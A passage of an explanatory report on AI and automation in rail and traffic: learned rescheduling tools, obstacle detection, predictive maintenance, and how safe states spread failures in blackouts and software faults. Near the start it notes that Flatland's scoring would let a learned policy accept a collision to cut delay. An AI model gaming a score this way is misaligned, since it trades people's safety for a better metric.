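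Their training also relied heavily on search. A tree search looked ahead in the simulator, and the networks learned to copy its decisions for trains that reached their destinations. In *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026) similarly trained agents to imitate conventional solvers, and improved on an earlier learned method by up to 23% on difficult Flatland problems. In DISPLIB, a separate real-time dispatching contest that ended in 2025, first prize went to a tree search and third to a method built on mathematical optimisation.

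The 2026 Flatland challenge has separate tracks for conventional optimisation and reinforcement learning, according to ECML PKDD's *Discovery Challenges*. The organisers planned to announce the winners on 6 July. The Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics* gives a late arrival a weight of 1 and a collision a weight of 250, so in principle a policy could improve its score by accepting a collision that saved enough delay. This is tolerable in a game, but on a real railway the interlocking has to prevent the collision however much delay it would save.

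### Deutsche Bahn's two assistants

Deutsche Bahn has two rescheduling assistants, and only one, KI Dispo, relies mainly on learning. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and suggests actions to dispatchers at DB Regio, the company's regional passenger business. It appears to be the tool that, according to Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB*, the company introduced on the Rhine-Main and Munich S-Bahn after a pilot in Stuttgart.

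The tool avoided 58,000 minutes of delay on those three networks in 2022, or about 160 minutes a day, according to Pitane Blue (2023). Munich's central S-Bahn line alone carries about 900 trains a day, so even if the whole saving had occurred there, it would have been less than 11 seconds per train. Most of the benefit may come on a few bad days. The 58,000-minute figure depends on an estimate of what dispatchers would have done without the tool.

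The other assistant, ADA-PMB, belongs to DB InfraGO, which must treat the trains of competing operators equally. In *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)*, Richta (2025) explains that the assistant turns the timetable, track restrictions and train data into a mathematical model, then searches for the plan with the least total delay at passenger stops. The target is to produce a plan within 60 seconds, or 30 seconds for an S-Bahn.

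Machine learning only provides hints for this search. One learned component picks likely speed profiles for trains and improves performance by up to about 10%. Another, which predicted whether two trains should swap places, brought no significant gain in tests, and the company does not use it. A bad hint could slow the search or leave a worse plan when time runs out, but the plan would still have to satisfy the engineers' constraints. *Sebastian Sehmisch wins TRA Young Researchers Award 2026* (TU Dresden, 2026) describes research that also combined machine learning with mathematical optimisation to save computing time.

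Fairness was a major reason for keeping learning out of the core. The optimiser's goal and constraints are explicit, so the company could show Germany's network regulator how the optimiser chooses between operators' trains. This would be much harder with a neural network. DB Regio has less need to show how such choices are made, since KI Dispo advises it on its own service.

A dispatcher accepts or rejects each ADA-PMB recommendation, and a signaller checks that it is safe and carries it out. On sections that no dispatcher supervises, the recommendation goes straight to the signaller, so one fewer person reviews it. This arrangement began between Munich and Lindau in 2025.

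In the Frankfurt area, staff followed 7,183 recommendations about the order of merging trains and did not follow 3,048. Trains that ran as recommended gained about 100 seconds against the timetable on average, although the effect varied widely between places. But staff chose which recommendations to follow, and may have ignored them in the messiest situations, where trains would have lost time anyway. Hiding a random share of the recommendations from staff would give a fairer estimate of the effect. ADA-PMB was running in four pilot regions in August 2025, with more planned.

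Another tool, KITT, translates messages between drivers and signallers for trains running between France and Germany. It recognises speech, translates standard phrases by fixed rules and uses machine learning for the rest. The fixed rules prevent the most safety-critical wording from being translated loosely. But they work from the output of speech recognition, so if that step gets a number wrong, the translation will contain the wrong number. Reading the message back would catch the error only if the speaker checked the number.

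Railways can also come to depend on this advice. In the second part of the same article, Richta warns that wrong or incomplete data almost inevitably produce wrong results, and that checking the data cannot fully solve the problem. As a railway relies more on such systems, it may need a fallback that works without AI and staff who know how to use it, though Urda shows that those staff might have very little time.

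### Detection range and braking distance

Obstacle detection is closer to control, because software can brake the train without human approval. In the German AutomatedTrain project, ETCS gives the train permission to move, and an obstacle detection system monitors the track. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the software sounds a warning or applies the service or emergency brake, depending on which zone an object is in. It also compares the sensor data with a digital map to avoid false detections.

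Each sensor has a different weakness. A single camera records fine detail but does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance accurately, but only up to 250 to 500 metres, according to *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025), while trains can need 1,000 metres to stop. *SynRailObs* (2025) finds lidar and radar less sensitive than cameras to weather and light, but more expensive.

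Detection ranges in trials vary widely. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports consistent detection of people at about 50 to 70 metres, and of trains and buffer stops at 70 to 90 metres, in a shunting yard in good daylight. An earlier EU project, SMART, reached 80 to 200 metres at medium range and up to 1,000 metres at long range, according to CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*.

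Suppliers quote the longer distances. RailwayPRO's *GoA4 shunting locomotive demonstration* gives 500 metres for a system combining radar and cameras on an Alstom shunting locomotive. Railmarket's *Successful test for recognizing of obstacles on train route* repeats a claim of 1,000 metres in all weather, from tests at Oosterhout in the Netherlands. ProRail, the Dutch track manager, was more cautious. Its *Automatic Shunting* (2023) calls the automatic shunting trial there successful overall but says that challenges remain, including finding room for the equipment in a locomotive.

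The table shows the highest speed from which a train could stop within each of these ranges, assuming the same braking as in the earlier ETCS example (0.7 m/s² after a 5-second delay).

| Detection range | Source of the figure | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | People in the Europe's Rail trial | 20–25 km/h |
| 70–90 m | Trains and buffer stops in the same trial | 25–30 km/h |
| 80–200 m | SMART, medium range | 28–49 km/h |
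| 250–500 m | Typical lidar | 56–83 km/h |
| 1,000 m | SMART's upper limit and the suppliers' claim | 123 km/h |

The measured range for people is enough for slow movements in a yard, though a locomotive with heavy wagons may brake less well. It is far too short for a main line. Even with 500 metres of warning, a train travelling at 160 km/h would hit the obstacle at about 143 km/h. Sensors on the train also cannot detect anything hidden by a bend, which is one reason SMART's successor added trackside and airborne equipment.

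Detection ranges are easier to find than error rates. In the yard trial, the remaining misses were mainly in distant or crowded scenes, while most false alarms came from people behind the safety line on a platform or trains on the next track in a curve. Europe's Rail calls these false alarms conservative, and they cause little disruption in a yard. On a passenger line, they would happen at stations throughout the day. If trains braked wrongly at one stop in 1,000, a fleet of 1,000 trains making 200 stops each per day would have 200 false stops a day. Engineers could make the detector less sensitive near platforms, but it might then miss people who fall onto the track there.

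Error rates should be measured separately for bad weather. The manufacturer CAF tested its driverless system in the Netherlands in heavy rain and night-time snow, which is a harder test than a yard in daylight. Railways also lack open collections of training recordings that adequately cover rare, dangerous events, according to Europe's Rail's *D7.6* (2026). Recordings from cars are a poor substitute because, as *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes, they seldom contain fallen trees or rocks.

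Researchers have begun to measure the performance of the drivers whom such a system would replace. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, published 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles, for different speeds, obstacle sizes, colour contrasts and protection systems. EU rules allow a simpler approval if a new system resembles the one it replaces, so these data could help to set a performance target for driverless trains. However, the data come from controlled experiments, and drivers who expect a test may be more alert than those at the end of a night shift.

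Main-line obstacle detection is still at the trial stage. Europe's Rail's *Technical enablers* sets a goal of readiness level 5 or 6 out of 9 for its perception system, roughly a prototype in realistic conditions. Europe's Rail's *D46.1* (2026) describes planned regional-line demonstrations that include reacting to obstacles and reading signals.

### Predicting faults in points, wheels and track

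By 2021 Deutsche Bahn had fitted 28,000 sets of points with sensors that measure the current the points' motors draw. Software compares each reading with reference data to predict failures, and in 2019 it predicted about 3,600. Richta counts this as AI, although such a comparison doesn't necessarily involve learning.

The 3,600 predictions alone don't show how accurate the system is, because Richta doesn't say how many failures it missed or how many false warnings it raised. For example, if another 2,400 sets of points had failed without warning, the system would have caught 60% of failures. If it had also raised 3,600 warnings about healthy points, half its warnings would have been false. False warnings are hard to count anyway, because once a technician has cleaned or adjusted the points, nobody can know whether they would have failed.

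A network that detects graffiti in camera images of regional trains in Hamburg has a published accuracy of 97%. Even that accuracy can mean many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show graffiti, and the network gets 3% of each kind wrong. It finds 48 or 49 of the 50 but also flags about 28 clean surfaces, so more than a third of its work orders are mistaken. A wasted trip by a cleaner costs little, so it is reasonable to create the orders automatically. If a network that detects cracked wheels had the same error rate, false alarms would take many sound trains out of service. Managers would be tempted to raise the threshold until alarms became rare, and the network would then miss more cracks.

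Deutsche Bahn also has AI-supported equipment for measuring wheelsets, but Richta gives no error rates for it. For track, *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* describes sensors on trains in ordinary service as an alternative to manual inspections, which are expensive and disrupt traffic. Such sensors could check the same rail many times a day.

### How a model can delay an inspection

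A maintenance model can influence when somebody next inspects a rail, although it does not set signals or apply brakes. Suppose a crack takes 100 days to grow from detectable to dangerous, and each inspection has a 90% chance of finding it. With an inspection every 30 days, at least three fall within that period. If their errors are independent, the chance that they all miss the crack is at most 0.1%.

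Suppose the railway adds a model that detects 80% of such cracks. If it keeps the inspections, the chance of missing the crack falls by a factor of five, to 0.02%. If it uses the model to justify inspecting only every 90 days, there may be just one inspection in time, and the chance rises by a factor of 20, to 2%. Running the model every day may not help, because if it misses an unusual crack today, it will probably miss it tomorrow.

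A railway can guard against this by lengthening the intervals gradually and continuing to inspect a random sample of the parts that the model rates as healthy. These inspections reduce the savings from using the model, but they are the only routine way to find out what it misses.

Richta's articles mention no accident to which a learned component contributed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because the articles explain uses and lessons rather than record incidents. Investigators could also easily overlook a maintenance model's part in an accident. After a derailment, they can examine the broken rail and check when it was last inspected, but to learn why nobody had inspected it sooner, they would need the model's old outputs and the version that produced them.

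## Whether safe states stop failures from spreading

A railway can tolerate mistakes by a dispatching model or an obstacle detector more easily if the worst result is a stopped train. Road engineers can likewise live with a faulty controller if the lights only start to flash. The argument for relying on safe states has four steps:

1. The equipment detects a fault.
2. It puts the train or junction into a state that cannot injure anyone.
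3. That state affects only the train or junction with the fault.
4. The harm from the fault is therefore limited.

The argument does not cover faults the equipment fails to detect, such as those at Fort Totten and Kajigaya. Even after a detected fault, a stopped train is safe only while something protects it from the train behind, and that protection was missing at Urda.

The claim that a safe state has only local effects is even weaker, because trains share tracks, junctions share roads, and all of them share electricity, software and repair staff.

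### What each safe state leaves to other people

| Equipment | State after a fault | What ends it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal with power | Flashing | A technician resets it | Road users, who have to take turns |
| Traffic signal without power | Dark | Power returns | Road users, who also have to notice the signal |
| Train | Stopped | A signaller's permission, a driver's reset or a technician's visit | Passengers on board and trains behind |
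| Driverless car | Stopped | Remote staff reply, or somebody moves it | Traffic behind, including ambulances |
| Power station | Disconnected | Operators reconnect it | Other power stations, which have to replace its output |

When drivers take turns at a flashing signal, fewer cars get through than under normal control. Suppose a large junction normally handles 2,500 cars an hour. If one car enters every 2 seconds when drivers take turns, only 1,800 get through, and the queues grow by 700 cars an hour. The queues can soon reach back to a neighbouring junction and block it, even if its lights are working.

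A dark signal is worse than a flashing one because drivers see no indication to stop. The conflict monitor and the flasher also need electricity, so a power cut can disable the safe state along with the signal.

### How a 20-minute stop delays 40 trains

On a metro line with 24 trains an hour, one is due every 2.5 minutes. A fault that closes both tracks for 20 minutes holds up eight trains in each direction. Many more then run late, because the waiting trains cannot all leave at once. If the stop lasts T minutes, trains are due every h minutes and the signalling lets them run no closer than m minutes apart, the number of late trains in each direction is about

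n = T / (h − m)

If trains can run 2 minutes apart, each late train is half a minute less late than the one before. About 40 trains run late, with a combined delay of about 400 minutes, and service is back on schedule 100 minutes after the stop began. If trains must run at least 2.4 minutes apart, 200 trains run late and recovery takes more than eight hours. Controllers can speed up recovery by cancelling trains, but then passengers wait longer for the next one.

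Passengers on a stopped train may also create a new danger by losing patience and climbing down onto the track. Staff then have to stop other trains and perhaps cut the power, which strands more people. After several bad incidents in autumn 2022, Britain's rail regulator, ORR, and its passenger watchdog, Transport Focus, investigated whether such delays were compromising safety and welfare (*Improving the passenger experience when trains become 'stranded'*, 2024).

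### Britain's 33-second frequency dip

Britain's electricity grid normally runs at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz), and the frequency falls when power stations produce less than customers use. At about 4.52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, several generators disconnected at nearly the same time, apparently after a lightning strike. The lost generation exceeded the reserve, so automatic equipment cut off 1.1 million customers to stop the frequency from falling further, according to UKERC's *What happened on August 9th*.

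Those customers accounted for only 3.2% of demand, and all had power again within about 40 minutes, according to a Cambridge presentation by Bialek (2019). The grid's safe state worked because it cut off a small part of the supply to save the rest.

Some trains did much worse. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) found that the frequency was below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds, with a low of 48.8 Hz. Within a fifth of a second of its passing 49 Hz, the software on 29 trains of two related types had disconnected their motors. Most other trains kept running. Drivers restarted seven of the 29, but the other 22 needed a technician with a laptop. Two more trains were trapped behind them. (Bialek gives a higher count of 60 affected trains, half of which drivers restarted.)

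The difference between the trains came from a safety improvement. With the older software, a driver could clear a shutdown by resetting the train's battery supply, without knowing what had caused the shutdown. The reset could restore power to a damaged component and start a fire. Siemens, the manufacturer, therefore changed the software so that only a technician could clear the shutdowns it classed as most serious, including those caused by low frequency.

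That rule makes sense for a burnt cable, which remains dangerous until somebody repairs it. The low-frequency shutdown, however, was meant to stop the train's power equipment from interfering with signalling circuits, and this danger ended when the frequency recovered, less than five minutes later. The original design would have restarted the motors automatically once the supply rose above 49.5 Hz.

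Siemens had also planned for faults that affect one train at a time. The operator first sent out 18 technicians, fewer than one per locked train, and some trains were hard to reach. Across the country, the disruption led to 371 cancellations, 220 part-cancellations and 14,428 minutes of delay, and full service took up to 24 hours to return. National Grid ESO, which ran the electricity system, wrote that the protection on some trains had not operated as expected. The regulator found that the protection had done exactly what its programmers specified, but that nobody had explicitly intended all the trains to lock at once.

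The regulator still thought the railway had coped well given how widespread the disturbance was, with little disruption to signalling. It asked Siemens to remove the lock triggered by low frequency and to review every other condition that triggered one. Such a review should cover how many trains could meet a condition at the same time, as well as how dangerous the condition is for a single train.

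### The Iberian blackout

All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12.30 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The blackout had several interacting causes, including oscillations, poor voltage control and the disconnection of generators, according to the expert panel's final report, published in March 2026 by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Voltage rose quickly, and more generators disconnected in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation.

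A power station disconnects at high voltage to protect its equipment. If it was helping to keep the voltage down, disconnecting it raises the voltage at other stations, which may then disconnect too. A rule that puts each station in a safe state can therefore bring down the network.

The blackout cut power to trains and traffic lights at the same time. It stopped 116 long- and medium-distance trains and affected 30,000 to 35,000 people, according to 10minhotel's *España intenta recuperarse tras un apagón histórico* (2025). Seven hours later, rescuers had still not evacuated 26 of the trains, including 14 on the Madrid–Seville line. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called trains the main problem that night, when 11 were still waiting in the least accessible places (La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez announces that "almost 50% of the national electricity supply* (2025)). One passenger told AP about a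 train that stopped in a tunnel, where people waited two hours for any news.

Each of those trains had stopped without hitting another, as the designers intended. The design included no way to get so many passengers out. A rescue locomotive or a fleet of buses can deal with one stranded train, but not with more than a hundred when roads are congested and phones are failing.

The railway also recovered more slowly than the grid. Operators restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants and help from France and Morocco (FAU, 2025), and by 6 a.m. the next day they had restored more than 99.5% of Spain's supply (Smartgridsinfo, 2025). Madrid's metro was fully running again that day, according to the Comunidad de Madrid, but commuter trains in Catalonia were still suspended while staff tested the lines (Ara, *Cercanías, the only service that has not recovered from the massive blackout*). Rail services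 across Spain did not return to near normal until the morning of 30 April (Bustos, 2025, *Rail transport in Spain returns to normal after blackout*).

The grid took about 17 hours to recover and the railway about 42. When power returns, trains and crews are in the wrong places, and a railway cannot run its morning timetable until it has moved them. Statistics that cover only the period of the fault leave out this disruption.

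### Driverless cars at dark signals

In San Francisco, a power cut on 20 December 2025 affected trains, traffic lights and driverless taxis. According to the utility PG&E, it began at 1.09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers. A substation fire caused the outage, but the peak came when PG&E cut more power so that firefighters could work safely, according to KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco*. This precaution also darkened more junctions. PG&E restored power to a final large group of 3,800 customers at about 4.30 a.m. on 23 December, as Fuentes (2025) reported in *Power restored to all of San Francisco after days-long outage, PG&E says*.

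Some subway trains stayed out of the tunnels because the outage had affected the train control computer and controllers could not see where trains were (International Business Times UK's *San Francisco Blackout Sparks Chaos After Substation Fire Cuts Power to 130,000*). SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025) describes how the city ran buses instead. Many bus drivers then had to cross areas without working traffic lights, so the railway's fallback depended on roads that the same power cut had disrupted. The city sent officers to direct traffic from Saturday to Monday and used generators to relight some of the most confusing junctions.

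Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Around 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual and replies slowed. Some cars waited at the junctions and blocked the traffic behind them.

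Such a backlog can build up quickly. If staff can answer 300 requests an hour and 400 arrive, 100 cars are waiting after an hour, and the next car to ask waits 20 minutes. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, Waymo would not tell city officials how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot work out how close it was to this limit beforehand.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car could stop several times. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo says some stops were unrelated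 to dark signals. Even if all of them were related, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved such a stop.

A small share was enough to hinder emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because of a disabled Waymo car, and two fires, including the substation fire itself, where Waymo cars got in the way. Another car held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, while 911 calls were about 40% above average. The city warns that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

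Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. Waymo stopped taking passengers at about 5.55 p.m., but reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The cars still had to drive back through the same dark junctions, and Waymo's own facilities had lost power that afternoon. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, some cars were blocking one another, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Remote staff who deal with each car separately would find this difficult.

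Waiting for confirmation was a reasonable precaution for one car at one dark signal, but it caused congestion when a hundred signals were dark. Drivers take turns when traffic lights fail, and the cars normally needed outside help to do this. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management and worried about what would happen in an earthquake.

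Waymo now has an alarm for sudden increases in requests and can mark an area as having lost power, so that cars there send fewer requests for human help. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at junctions where drivers may not realise that they have to stop. Any learned controller that requests human help when its confidence is low would involve the same trade-off. Unusual conditions tend to lower confidence across a whole fleet at once, so a company has to employ enough staff for the peak in requests or let the cars proceed without human help more often.

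### A faulty update and false stop commands in Poland

Software can also cause a shared fault without a power cut. On 17 March 2022, a software update caused signalling computers in Poland to code the date wrongly. *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report by Poland's national audit office (NIK), counts 457 cancelled trains and 128,579 minutes of delay. Delayed passenger trains ran an average of 55 minutes late, and delayed freight trains more than six hours late.

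The failure disabled 19 control centres and 1,123 kilometres of line, according to Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. That is about 6% of Poland's network, yet according to the audit, traffic stopped on about 80% of lines. TVN24's *Major traffic control outage halts trains across Poland* (2022) reported the minister's statement at the time that the outage affected 80% of rail traffic, which is easier to reconcile with 1,123 kilometres. Either way, the effects reached far beyond the disabled centres. The minister also said that identical faults had appeared in India and Singapore, and separate control centres offer little protection against an error that is installed in all of them.

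Outsiders can trigger a train's safe state to cause disruption, as they can with Michigan's traffic signals. An emergency radio system can stop Polish trains remotely, and in August 2023 people sent false commands over it. More than 20 trains stopped near Szczecin at about 11.30 p.m. on the first night, and traffic resumed around 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. A few days later, false commands stopped 25 trains in four regions (Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*).

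The head of the company that runs the tracks said that staff check a suspicious command by phone and that trains move again within minutes (Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*). Restarting trains took much longer on the first night near Szczecin. The problem was old but had suddenly drawn attention; the railway magazine Z Biegiem Szyn, citing the regulator, put unlawful uses of the stop command at about 500 a year. It also continued afterwards, and Poland's security agency later arrested a man who had been stopping trains around Wrocław for more than a year (ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop ujęty na gorącym uczynku*).

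An emergency stop has to be quick and easy to use, which makes it hard to protect from misuse. If the railway required too much proof of who sent a command, a real warning might arrive too late. But frequent false alarms are dangerous too, because staff who are used to them may dismiss a real one. Better authentication is worth adding if it causes no noticeable delay.

### Vehicles that cannot stop

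The record supports the argument that safe states stop failures from spreading when the risk is a collision between trains under the same working protection system. Neither the British frequency dip nor the Iberian blackout caused such a collision, although the blackout stopped more than a hundred trains without warning. The argument fails for lost service and slow restarts, which do more harm when more machines stop together. It also fails when one system's stopped vehicles obstruct another system, as happened with the delayed ambulance in San Francisco.

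An aircraft in flight has no safe state comparable to a stopped train, so its flight controls have to keep working after a fault until it lands. Engineers call this fail-operational design. It requires spare computers, sensors and power supplies that can take over at once, and evidence that they will not all fail together. Butler and Finelli's flight-control example shows how hard that evidence is to obtain. A railway can accept far more component failures because most of them only delay trains.

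Stopping is not always the best option for a train either. Railways generally try to get a burning train out of a tunnel before they stop it, because smoke trapped in the tunnel may kill people. Even without a fire, a stop in a tunnel becomes more dangerous as the hours pass and the batteries for lighting and ventilation run down.

Railways could therefore borrow some of the aircraft designers' approach for the minutes after a stop. A battery large enough to move a train slowly to the nearest station would have helped many of the passengers stranded in Spain, though it would add weight and cost to every journey. Signals and train protection might have no power while the train moved, so it would also need a fixed low speed limit like the one Renfe introduced after Urda.
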